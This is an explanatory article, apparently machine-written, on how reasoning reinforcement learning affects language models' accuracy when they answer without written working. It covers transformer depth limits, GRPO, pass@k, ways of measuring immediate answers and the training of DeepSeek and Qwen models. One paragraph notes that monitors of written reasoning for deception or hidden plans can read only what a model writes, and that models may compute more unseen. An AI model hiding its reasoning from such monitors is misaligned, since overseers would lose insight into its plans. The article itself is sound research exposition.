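# Immediate-answer accuracy of language models before and after reasoning reinforcement learning

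## Background: written reasoning and the training that rewards it

A large language model can state its answer in its first words, called an immediate answer, or write out its working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought (CoT) or written reasoning. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained many models to write at length before they answer, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to favor those that score well. These reasoning models do far better at mathematics and programming when they can write first, but the training could improve, worsen or have no effect on their immediate answers.

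### Tokens and forward passes

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes text. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, adds a code for the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position use information from the positions before it, and then a feed-forward step transforms each position's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To get the next token, the software appends the chosen one to the text and runs the network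 again.

A longer prompt adds parallel computation to a forward pass but does not add sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward pass through L layers as a circuit in which information travels at most L steps, however long the input is. To take more sequential steps, the model must generate a token and read it back as input.

Suppose seven boxes hold 16 pencils each, and a teacher hands out 38 of the pencils and splits the rest evenly between two classes. How many does each class get? A model that answers "37" immediately has to multiply, subtract and halve within one forward pass, and each operation needs the result of the one before. A model that writes "7 × 16 = 112, 112 − 38 = 74, 74 ÷ 2 = 37" has less to compute at each step. For example, once it has written 112, it only has to subtract 38 to get 74.

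A network with dozens of layers has room for three small operations, so its immediate answer may well be right. Longer chains of dependent steps are harder. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence without written steps. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any computation that a circuit of T logic gates can.

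He and colleagues turned this limit into a score by defining a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that a transformer cannot beat this ceiling without the content of its written reasoning, however it was trained. One task amounts to tracking five objects through a long list of shuffles, and its ceiling is chance accuracy. The researchers trained small transformers on this task, with and without RL. In both cases, the models solved every length tested when they used written steps and fell to chance without them. The result limits how accurate immediate answers can be after reasoning RL, but it does not predict how RL will change them. Most questions have no known ceiling, and a model may score well below the ceiling, so its immediate answers could become more or less accurate.

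Language models are much less accurate at mathematics when they answer without written working. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in which the accuracy of a model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. He and colleagues erased the working of open reasoning models on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible in one pass on those benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the limits of a single pass and how much from the shortcomings of these particular models.

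Written reasoning also helps with plain recall, which is harder to explain. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found gains even on questions that ask for a single fact. Some of the gain didn't depend on what the reasoning said. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, got 45.7% of one set of factual questions right with reasoning off, and 55.4% when they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Full reasoning did better, largely because the model wrote down related facts that helped it retrieve the answer. On He and colleagues' account, the filler gives the network more positions to compute at but no more steps in sequence. If so, the network was already deep enough to reach the extra answers it had been missing.

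### The stages of training

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and each error leads to a small change in its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests.

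The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. An instruct model is one trained to follow requests, through SFT and often further steps, but not to reason at length before answering.

Reasoning RL does not use example solutions. The model writes its own working, and a program checks only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave the clearest early account, in which RL was applied directly to the V3 base model without SFT. A short template instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer. The program compared final answers with known solutions, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave a second reward for keeping the reasoning inside set markers. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, and its responses grew steadily longer.

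R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in a longer sequence of stages, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes. The company fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied RL. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of them. A last round of RL covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. R1's behavior therefore comes from both RL and a large body of new SFT data, and either could have changed its immediate answers.

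Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. Developers collect the written reasoning of a strong model, the teacher, and fine-tune a weaker one, the student, to imitate it. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way on R1's output. The student can learn more than a style of reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared one of DeepSeek's students with a student they trained themselves, using only questions the base model could already sometimes solve. Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's solved appreciably more of the problems the base model had been unable to solve. The researchers attribute this to new knowledge in the teacher's text. Such knowledge alone might improve a distilled model's immediate answers.

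### Group relative policy optimization

R1 and many later open reasoning models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as a lighter version of an older method, PPO. PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops this network and instead compares attempts at the same question with one another.

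Training repeats a short cycle. The model first writes a group of G responses to one question, sampled with some randomness so that they differ; DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero. A program then gives each response i a reward r_i, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. From the rewards it calculates each response's advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its group:

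A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The last step adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. To keep the changes small, the training objective limits how much a single update can gain from shifting any probability and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.

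Suppose the model writes four responses to the pencil problem and only the first ends in 37. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 74 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 56 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token of the first response receives a weight of +1.73, including tokens in clumsy or needless steps. If three of the four responses had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean and the question would have contributed nothing to the update, a point Kim and colleagues emphasize.

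The program scores only the final answer, not the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks the trained model's answer hardly depends on its written reasoning, and that RL without written reasoning brings similar gains on those tasks.

This training affects immediate answers only indirectly. A model uses the same weights for every token, so an update that makes good reasoning more likely also changes the weights that produce immediate answers. But the training responses begin with reasoning, so immediate answers are never rewarded. Producing the final answer after reasoning also gives the model little practice at answering immediately, because the finished reasoning is already in its context and it can often just copy the result.

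### pass@k

Much of the debate over what RL teaches relies on pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k sampled attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in one attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows unless p is practically zero. Sampling many attempts therefore shows which questions a model can solve at all.

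Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two questions, and a base model answers the first correctly 30% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Its accuracy is 17.5%, and with 100 attempts at each question it will almost surely solve both. If RL raises the success rate on the first question to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, accuracy rises to 45%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

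In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families. The RL models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version at k = 128. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to the all-wrong groups described above, because hard questions seldom yield a correct response to reinforce and so the updates come mostly from easier ones.

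More recent work suggests that RL may need to change only a few of a base model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy from RL.

Whether RL can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond the base model's is not settled. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small base model on correct solutions, either its own or those of its RL version. Its own solutions raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to only 63.4%, while the RL version's raised it to 74.2%, which suggests that RL had produced better solutions than the base model usually writes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues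 that RL can extend capacity beyond the base model's when the training follows a curriculum. In all of these comparisons, the models could write before answering, so the results apply to immediate answers only by analogy.

### Three expectations

Reasoning RL may improve immediate answers. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, argue that RL teaches a model to navigate knowledge it already has, without adding facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that models have stored but fail to recall directly. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also propose using RL to train better recall. These researchers are mostly concerned with recall during written reasoning, and immediate answers would improve only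 if the skill carried over to a single forward pass.

Reasoning RL may change the accuracy of immediate answers very little. Yue and colleagues argue that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce, and that its reasoning ability stays within the base model's bounds. If training mainly changes which line of written reasoning a model follows, there is little reason to expect it to change what the model can work out before writing anything.

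Reasoning RL may instead make immediate answers less accurate. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) describes RL on written reasoning as teaching models "to avoid making major inferential transitions internally" and to spread small steps over many tokens instead. A model trained this way could lose some of its ability to make large inferences without writing out the steps. The paper did not test its description of the training, since its benchmark excluded reasoning models.

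The effect of reasoning RL on immediate answers matters to people who monitor written reasoning for signs of deception or hidden plans, because they can read only what a model writes. If the training makes immediate answers more accurate, models can work out more without writing it down, whereas a drop in accuracy would mean they depend more on text that a monitor can check.

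## What counts as an immediate answer

An immediate answer is a result that the model states in its first tokens, before any working, whether visible to the user or hidden. If a model replies "37, because 7 × 16 = 112...", the 37 is an immediate answer. The model generates text from left to right, so the explanation cannot have influenced the number. If the reply begins with "7 × 16 = 112", the 37 that follows is not an immediate answer, however short the working. A grader therefore has to score the first answer in a reply, even if the model corrects itself later.

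The definition suits short answers best. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the model computes it in one forward pass. A long name or number takes several passes, and each pass can use the tokens already produced, which gives the model a few extra steps. The definition is no use for questions that ask for a proof, because the answer is itself the working.

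Researchers have tested models "without reasoning" in at least five ways, and not all of them produce immediate answers.

| Measurement | Text before the answer | Computation before the answer | Immediate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply forced to begin with the answer | None | One forward pass for the first token | Yes |
| Forced answer after filler | Meaningless text from the researcher | More positions, but no more steps in sequence | Yes, with extra parallel computation |
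| Emptied reasoning block | Whatever the model writes after the block | More steps with every token written | Only if the reply begins with the answer |
| Non-thinking mode | Whatever the model writes in its reply | More steps with every token written | Only if the reply begins with the answer |
| "Answer only" request with reasoning left on | A full reasoning block, sometimes hidden | Often thousands of steps | No |

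### Forcing the first token

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used a very strict version of the test on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. Each prompt gave a multiple-choice question, asked for a single letter, and ended with an empty, closed reasoning block. The researchers let the model generate exactly one token and took the answer letter with the highest probability as its answer.

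This leaves the models no room to reason before answering. They scored 30.8–42.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options, they scored 40.4–50.4%. When the researchers put the model's full reasoning back into the block, scores rose to 49.0–73.1% on GPQA Diamond and 61.1–79.4% on MMLU-Pro.

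The method needs a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities. For open questions, a researcher can instead write the opening of the reply, such as "Answer:", and let the model continue.

### Filler before the answer

A researcher can also put meaningless text between the question and the forced answer. Like any longer prompt, this filler adds only parallel computation, which *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) calls "wider" computation. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that if the filler grows polynomially with the input length, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that can take a majority vote of their inputs.

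To find out whether any three of ten given numbers add up to 100, a network could in principle check all 120 combinations in parallel, each at a different filler position. The pencil problem can't be split up this way, because the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes transformers that could not solve certain parallel problems without filler but learned to solve them perfectly with it.

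Those transformers were trained specifically to use filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that filler did not help general-purpose models released before 2024 but did improve newer models' results on competition mathematics.

Gekhman and colleagues studied factual recall in three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a varied set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode. Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Weaker models tended to gain more. Reasoning helped no more on questions labeled as multi-step or requiring reasoning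 than on simple ones, although the set had too few of them for a firm comparison.

One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repeated "Let me think." to test how much of this gain came from computation alone. The filler raised single-try accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions and from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified. Full reasoning scored 56.9% and 27.9% on slightly smaller selections of the two sets, so filler recovered most of the single-try gain.

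The extra positions in the long filler help produce this rise. The filler sat inside the reasoning block, so the model was running in its "on" mode. If its training contained more examples with reasoning on than off, it might answer better in that mode whatever the block contained. To test this, the researchers added a condition in which the block held "Let me think." only once, so that it differed from the long filler only in length. The long filler did consistently better. For example, the model gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame with reasoning off and with the single phrase, but the right year, 2018, with the long filler.

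In the control, only the gap between the single phrase and the repeated one isolates the effect of length. The rise from 20.6% to 26.2% is between the "off" mode and the "on" mode, so part of it may come from a trained preference for "on" rather than from computation.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens and then shrank. This may help explain why Ballon and colleagues found that filling the reasoning block with random tokens changed accuracy by only −3.9 to +4.2 percentage points. Their filler was as long as the model's full reasoning, which for Qwen3 models often runs to several thousand tokens. They also used different models, multiple-choice questions and random tokens instead of ordinary words, so the two results do not contradict each other.

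Text that carries information about the question counts as working rather than filler, even if it only lists recalled facts and deduces nothing from them. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. The model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after reading a list of the other kings, but not after reading the same amount of dummy text. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning that contained only correct facts was followed by a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for reasoning that contained at least one false fact.

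All of these comparisons use the same weights in both modes, so they measure what written reasoning adds after training is over. They don't show whether reasoning RL improved or damaged the answers the model gives without written reasoning. A researcher would need the same model's "off" score from before the training to determine that.

### Emptying the reasoning block

Most open reasoning models enclose their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. A researcher can write both markers in advance, so that the model starts its reply as if it had finished reasoning. Ballon and colleagues did this and also limited the reply to one token. Without such a limit, the model can reason in the reply.

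Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, set no such limit. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They filled its reasoning block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let it continue, a method they call NoThinking. In one example, the prompt also asked the model to answer an AIME problem directly, without any thinking process. The model still wrote a 373-token solution that applied the rules of logarithms line by line and reached the answer, 25, at the end. With its normal reasoning it used 6,099 tokens. Neither answer was immediate, because the model wrote out its working first in both cases.

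The study's best-known result comes from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, where NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal reasoning 28.9% with about 700 tokens each. The researchers enforced this budget by interrupting any reply that reached the limit and appending "Final Answer:" to make the model answer. Normal reasoning often needs far more than 700 tokens, so it tended to be interrupted in the middle of a search, while a compact solution was more likely to be finished. With only 700 tokens, a short solution can therefore work better than the first part of a long exploration. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning scored higher on a single try.

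Ma and colleagues also compared the distilled model with Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same size and architecture but lacks the special reasoning training. Even with its reasoning block skipped, the distilled model did much better on AIME, programming problems and formal theorem proving. On AMC 2023 and a set of olympiad problems, the instruct model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Training on long reasoning thus seems to have improved the ordinary solutions the model writes outside the block.

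That is a real benefit, but it is little evidence about immediate answers, because both models were writing solutions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RL, because the distilled model learned by imitating R1's text and the instruct model had further training of its own from the same base model. Setting the budget to zero would have made the study a test of immediate answers, since "Final Answer:" would then have directly followed the empty block.

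### Non-thinking modes

Hybrid models such as Qwen3 offer the empty block as a setting. In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, the software adds four tokens to the end of the prompt: the opening marker, a blank line, the closing marker and another blank line. Nothing prevents the model from reasoning afterwards, but it has learned to respond to the block as a signal. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They took the 5% of attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step) that attended most to these four tokens and stopped those heads from attending to them. Qwen3-8B's internal activations then moved 78% of the way to its thinking mode, measured along the direction that separates the two modes.

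Replies in non-thinking mode can be long. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B in this mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 24.0% with an average of 4,062 tokens, while the older model scored 6.7% with 1,729. The researchers also had another language model check replies from three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning outside the thinking block in 92–100% of the replies. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt itself asked the model to reason step by step.

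Both models that Wang and colleagues compare write out their working, though one writes more and revises it more often. They treat the older model as a baseline without reasoning because its replies never contained words such as "wait" or "hmm", but 1,729 tokens is plenty of space for a worked solution.

They also trained models of their own from a single base model, which removes many of the differences between Qwen generations. They trained one on short solutions alone and another on a mixture of short solutions and long reasoning. On MATH-500 in non-thinking mode, the mixed model scored 77.4% and wrote an average of 2,971 tokens, while the model trained on short solutions scored 53.1% and wrote 430. Because the mixed model wrote so much more, its higher accuracy alone doesn't show that training on long reasoning made it better at answering without reasoning.

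RL can create the same illusion. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO entirely in non-thinking mode, and its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its replies also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words of reflection became ten times as common. As the trained model wrote, the researchers reset the part of its activations that distinguishes thinking from non-thinking mode to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain and shortened the replies to about 4,200 tokens.

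Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar pattern across three models and three training methods, including supervised fine-tuning. In the nine trained versions that improved and moved toward thinking mode, between 42% and 79% of the gain depended on that movement. They also reproduced most of the best gains without training, by pushing the original model's activations in the same direction.

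These experiments trained models in non-thinking mode, whereas ordinary reasoning RL rewards answers that follow a reasoning block. They still show that a non-thinking score can rise because the model starts to reason in its reply. On mathematics, a non-thinking score is evidence about immediate answers only if researchers also limit the reply or check where the answer appears in it. The risk that the model reasons before answering is smaller for a question such as "Who is the author of [X]?", where a natural reply begins with the name.

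### Asking for the answer only

The simplest approach is to ask the model to reply with nothing but the answer. An instruct model may then answer immediately, but a reasoning model can comply and still reason first, because the request applies only to the final reply.

Ballon and colleagues told models to answer with a single letter in both conditions of their experiment. With reasoning on, the models wrote a full reasoning text before giving the letter, whereas an empty reasoning block made them give it at once. The visible replies look alike, but accuracy differed by 18 to 33 percentage points between the two conditions.

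The problem is harder to spot when a company hides the reasoning from users. A one-word reply may follow thousands of unseen tokens, even when the researcher requested an immediate answer. OpenAI's models have settings for reasoning effort, but the lowest available is not always zero. Some Gemini models cannot switch reasoning off at all, which *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* had to work around. Where a provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, a researcher can at least discard replies that used any.

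### Invalid replies and the format effect

Even a properly forced answer can be misleading if the model handles the format poorly. A format effect is a change in score caused by this difficulty rather than by the model's knowledge or problem-solving ability. Reasoning RL could plausibly cause one, because every response it rewards begins with reasoning. A model trained this way may start with "Okay, let's see" where the grader expects a number.

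Suppose researchers put 100 questions to a model before and after RL and allow only a few tokens for each reply.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong | 60 | 49 |
| Invalid | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 40% | 36% |
| Accuracy over valid replies | 40% | 42% |

The score fell to 36% if the 15 invalid replies count as wrong, but rose to 42% if they are left out. The lower figure is the right one for a user who needs an immediate answer and gets "Okay, let's see" instead. The higher figure is closer to what the model can work out in a single pass, but it may overstate that ability, because leaving out the invalid replies makes the test easier if they came mostly on hard questions.

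Comparing both versions on the 85 questions that both answered validly shows whether accuracy changed. If the original model got 38 of those right, the trained model's 36 is a slight decline, and the apparent rise to 42% came from dropping hard questions. If the original model got only 32 right, the trained model did better on the same questions, and the fall to 36% came from the format.

A fair report would give the number of right, wrong and invalid replies for each model, both percentages, and the comparison on shared questions. It would also describe what the invalid replies contained, because a refusal, a reply that ran out of tokens and a correct answer in the wrong notation have different causes, and the last is a fault of the grader. Replies that include working before a correct answer should also count as invalid, because otherwise the model gets credit for reasoning that the test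 was meant to exclude.

The report should also include the uncertainty of the result. With 100 questions, a change of four points could easily be due to chance. Ballon and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model gets right under one condition and wrong under the other. The same test can compare a model before and after training.

Existing studies handle invalid replies differently. Zhu and colleagues count a reply as wrong if its final answer is not in a box, a common answer format in mathematics benchmarks. Ballon and colleagues always take the most likely letter, even when the model gives most of its probability to a token that is not a letter, so they never get an invalid reply. They record the probability given to non-letter tokens separately, and for the Qwen3 models it tended to be higher when the model had little or no reasoning to go on.

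Their method does not remove all format effects. Qwen3-8B often wrote its answer in a box at the end of its reasoning, which made it favor the letter A when it then had to produce a bare letter. Its accuracy was much lower when it was given all of its reasoning than when it was given 90%, and its final accuracy was below that of the smaller Qwen3-4B. A format effect can therefore be large even when the model has already worked out the answer.

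## How the compared DeepSeek and Qwen models differ

A difference between two models' immediate answers is evidence about reasoning RL only if RL is the main way the models differ. Many comparisons use models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Alibaba's model family, because both developers publish their models' weights and describe the training in some detail. According to those descriptions, most of the available pairs differ in much more than RL.

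### V3-Base and R1-Zero

DeepSeek built V3, R1-Zero and R1 on the same base model, V3-Base. All four have the same architecture, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. They differ only in what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

| Model | Training after V3-Base |
|---|---|
| V3-Base | None |
| R1-Zero | 10,400 steps of reasoning RL |
| V3 | Fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples, then RL on a broad mix of tasks |
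| R1 | Fine-tuning on 804,745 examples, most of them reasoning from an earlier RL-trained model, then 1,700 steps of RL |

V3-Base and R1-Zero are the cleanest pair to compare in either family because they differ only in RL training, during which R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses. Any difference between their immediate answers must come from that training or from how the researcher tested the two models.

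According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base's pretraining text came from web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The text also included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a good deal of written reasoning. R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, so this pretraining text cannot explain a difference between the two models.

However, the RL run trained the model on particular subjects as well as encouraging reasoning in general. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The science questions were multiple-choice, and the model was rewarded for picking the right option, so the training could also have strengthened some specific scientific knowledge.

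R1-Zero also had a direct incentive not to answer immediately, because its training rewarded putting the reasoning inside set markers as much as it rewarded a correct answer. Answering the pencil problem with just "37" would have missed the format reward. A drop in its immediate answers could therefore be an effect of that reward.

A prompt that suits one model could also put the other at a disadvantage. Developers usually test a base model such as V3-Base with a few example questions and answers in the prompt. But DeepSeek found that such examples consistently made R1 worse, and R1-Zero may have the same weakness. A careful test would fix the opening words of both models' replies and run each model with and without examples.

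### V3 and R1

V3 came out in December 2024, a month before R1, and replies without a separate reasoning block. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that V3 already reflects some reasoning reinforcement learning, so it is only partly a "before" model for R1.

DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to create V3's fine-tuning examples in mathematics, programming and logic. R1's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted to use directly, so DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain on both ordinary answers and R1's answers paired with an instruction to reflect and check. During RL, each expert learned to use patterns from R1's answers even without the instruction. DeepSeek then sampled responses from the experts and kept the good ones as training examples for V3.

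DeepSeek tested this method on an older model, V2.5. It trained one version on short worked solutions and another on the experts' data. The first scored 74.6% on MATH-500 with replies averaging 769 tokens, and the second scored 83.2% with replies averaging 1,510 tokens. Training on data from a reasoning model therefore made an ordinary chat model more accurate and led it to write out more of its working.

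DeepSeek also trained V3 with RL. It used GRPO and, on some mathematics and programming problems, the same kind of automatic checks as for R1-Zero. V3 writes its working in the reply, so training on these problems was also a form of reasoning RL, although DeepSeek mixed them with writing, role-play and general questions.

DeepSeek also used V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning into readable examples and to judge some of the answers in R1's later training data. It reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1 as well. Since each model contributed to the other's training, they are not simply earlier and later versions of one model.

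R1's main set of supervised examples had the following content.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

This comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, and three-quarters of the examples are mathematics or programming. The general examples include factual questions, writing and translation, and the simplest have no reasoning before the reply.

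DeepSeek started again from V3-Base after the first round of RL, so that round influenced R1 only through the reasoning it contributed to these examples. R1 itself was trained with RL for just the final 1,700 steps, and the last 400 of those also rewarded general helpfulness and safety.

If training on long reasoning changes immediate answers, V3 has probably already changed somewhat, and comparing it with R1 would understate the effect. R1's other training data could shift the result in either direction. A gap near zero between V3 and R1 would therefore not show that reasoning RL has no effect.

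Each training stage can affect accuracy substantially. DeepSeek tested R1's intermediate versions, all with written reasoning, on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. Accuracy was 17.8% after training on the first few thousand readable examples, 28.2% after the first RL stage, 24.9% after the large fine-tuning stage and 30.1% at the end. The versions just before and after the first RL stage would make another pair that differs only in RL, but their published scores do not include immediate answers.

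### V3.1

DeepSeek later put both modes into one model, V3.1, which it describes as a hybrid that changes mode with the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. Before training V3.1 to chat and reason, DeepSeek continued pretraining V3's base model on another 840 billion tokens, about 6% of the original amount, mainly so that it could handle longer texts. V3 and V3.1 therefore have slightly different base models.

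Scores listed by NVIDIA put V3.1's non-thinking mode ahead of V3-0324, an update of V3.

| Test | V3-0324 | V3.1, non-thinking | V3.1, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 90.5 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.0 | 56.4 | 74.8 |

MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The gains over V3-0324 could come from the extra pretraining, new supervised data, reinforcement learning or longer replies. The scores are reported without reply lengths.

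V3.1's own two modes share the same weights, but comparing them cannot isolate the effect of RL either, since both come after it.

### The pretraining of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

Comparisons of Qwen models usually use a Qwen2.5 instruct model as "before" and Qwen3 in non-thinking mode as "after". Both Wang and colleagues and Qwen's developers make this comparison. Unlike DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models do not share a base model.

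According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, compared with half as many tokens and 29 languages for Qwen2.5. Roughly the first 30 trillion tokens were general text. The next 5 trillion were of higher quality and contained more science, programming, reasoning and synthetic text. Finally, the models trained on long documents.

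Qwen's developers used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of this data, in the form of textbooks, instructions, code, and questions with answers. A base model trained on so many questions and answers might well give better immediate answers before any RL.

The developers also made small changes to the architecture, mainly in the attention step. The model sizes differ slightly, so the closest counterpart of Qwen3-8B is Qwen2.5-7B.

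### Qwen3's four later stages

After pretraining, Qwen's developers trained the two largest models of their type, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, in four stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning about mathematics, programming, logic and science. An earlier Qwen reasoning model, QwQ-32B, generated the candidate solutions. To discourage guessing, the developers removed every question that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer correctly without written reasoning, which left questions that a model would likely get wrong if it answered immediately. They also removed solutions that showed clear signs of guesswork.

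Reasoning RL came second and used GRPO on only 3,995 questions, chosen to be as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

In the third stage, the developers merged the thinking and non-thinking modes with more supervised fine-tuning. The RL-trained model generated the examples with thinking. The examples without thinking covered programming, mathematics, question answering, translation, writing and other tasks, and each had an empty reasoning block before the reply. The technical report does not name the source of these replies, but The Batch's *ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1, Johnson & Johnson Reveals AI Strategy* attributes them to Qwen3 models still in training. If that is right, the developers trained the non-thinking mode partly on replies from models that had already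 undergone reasoning RL.

The fourth stage was general RL on more than 20 kinds of task. It rewarded the model for following instructions and formats, using tools and giving replies that people prefer, among other things.

The developers published scores for Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages.

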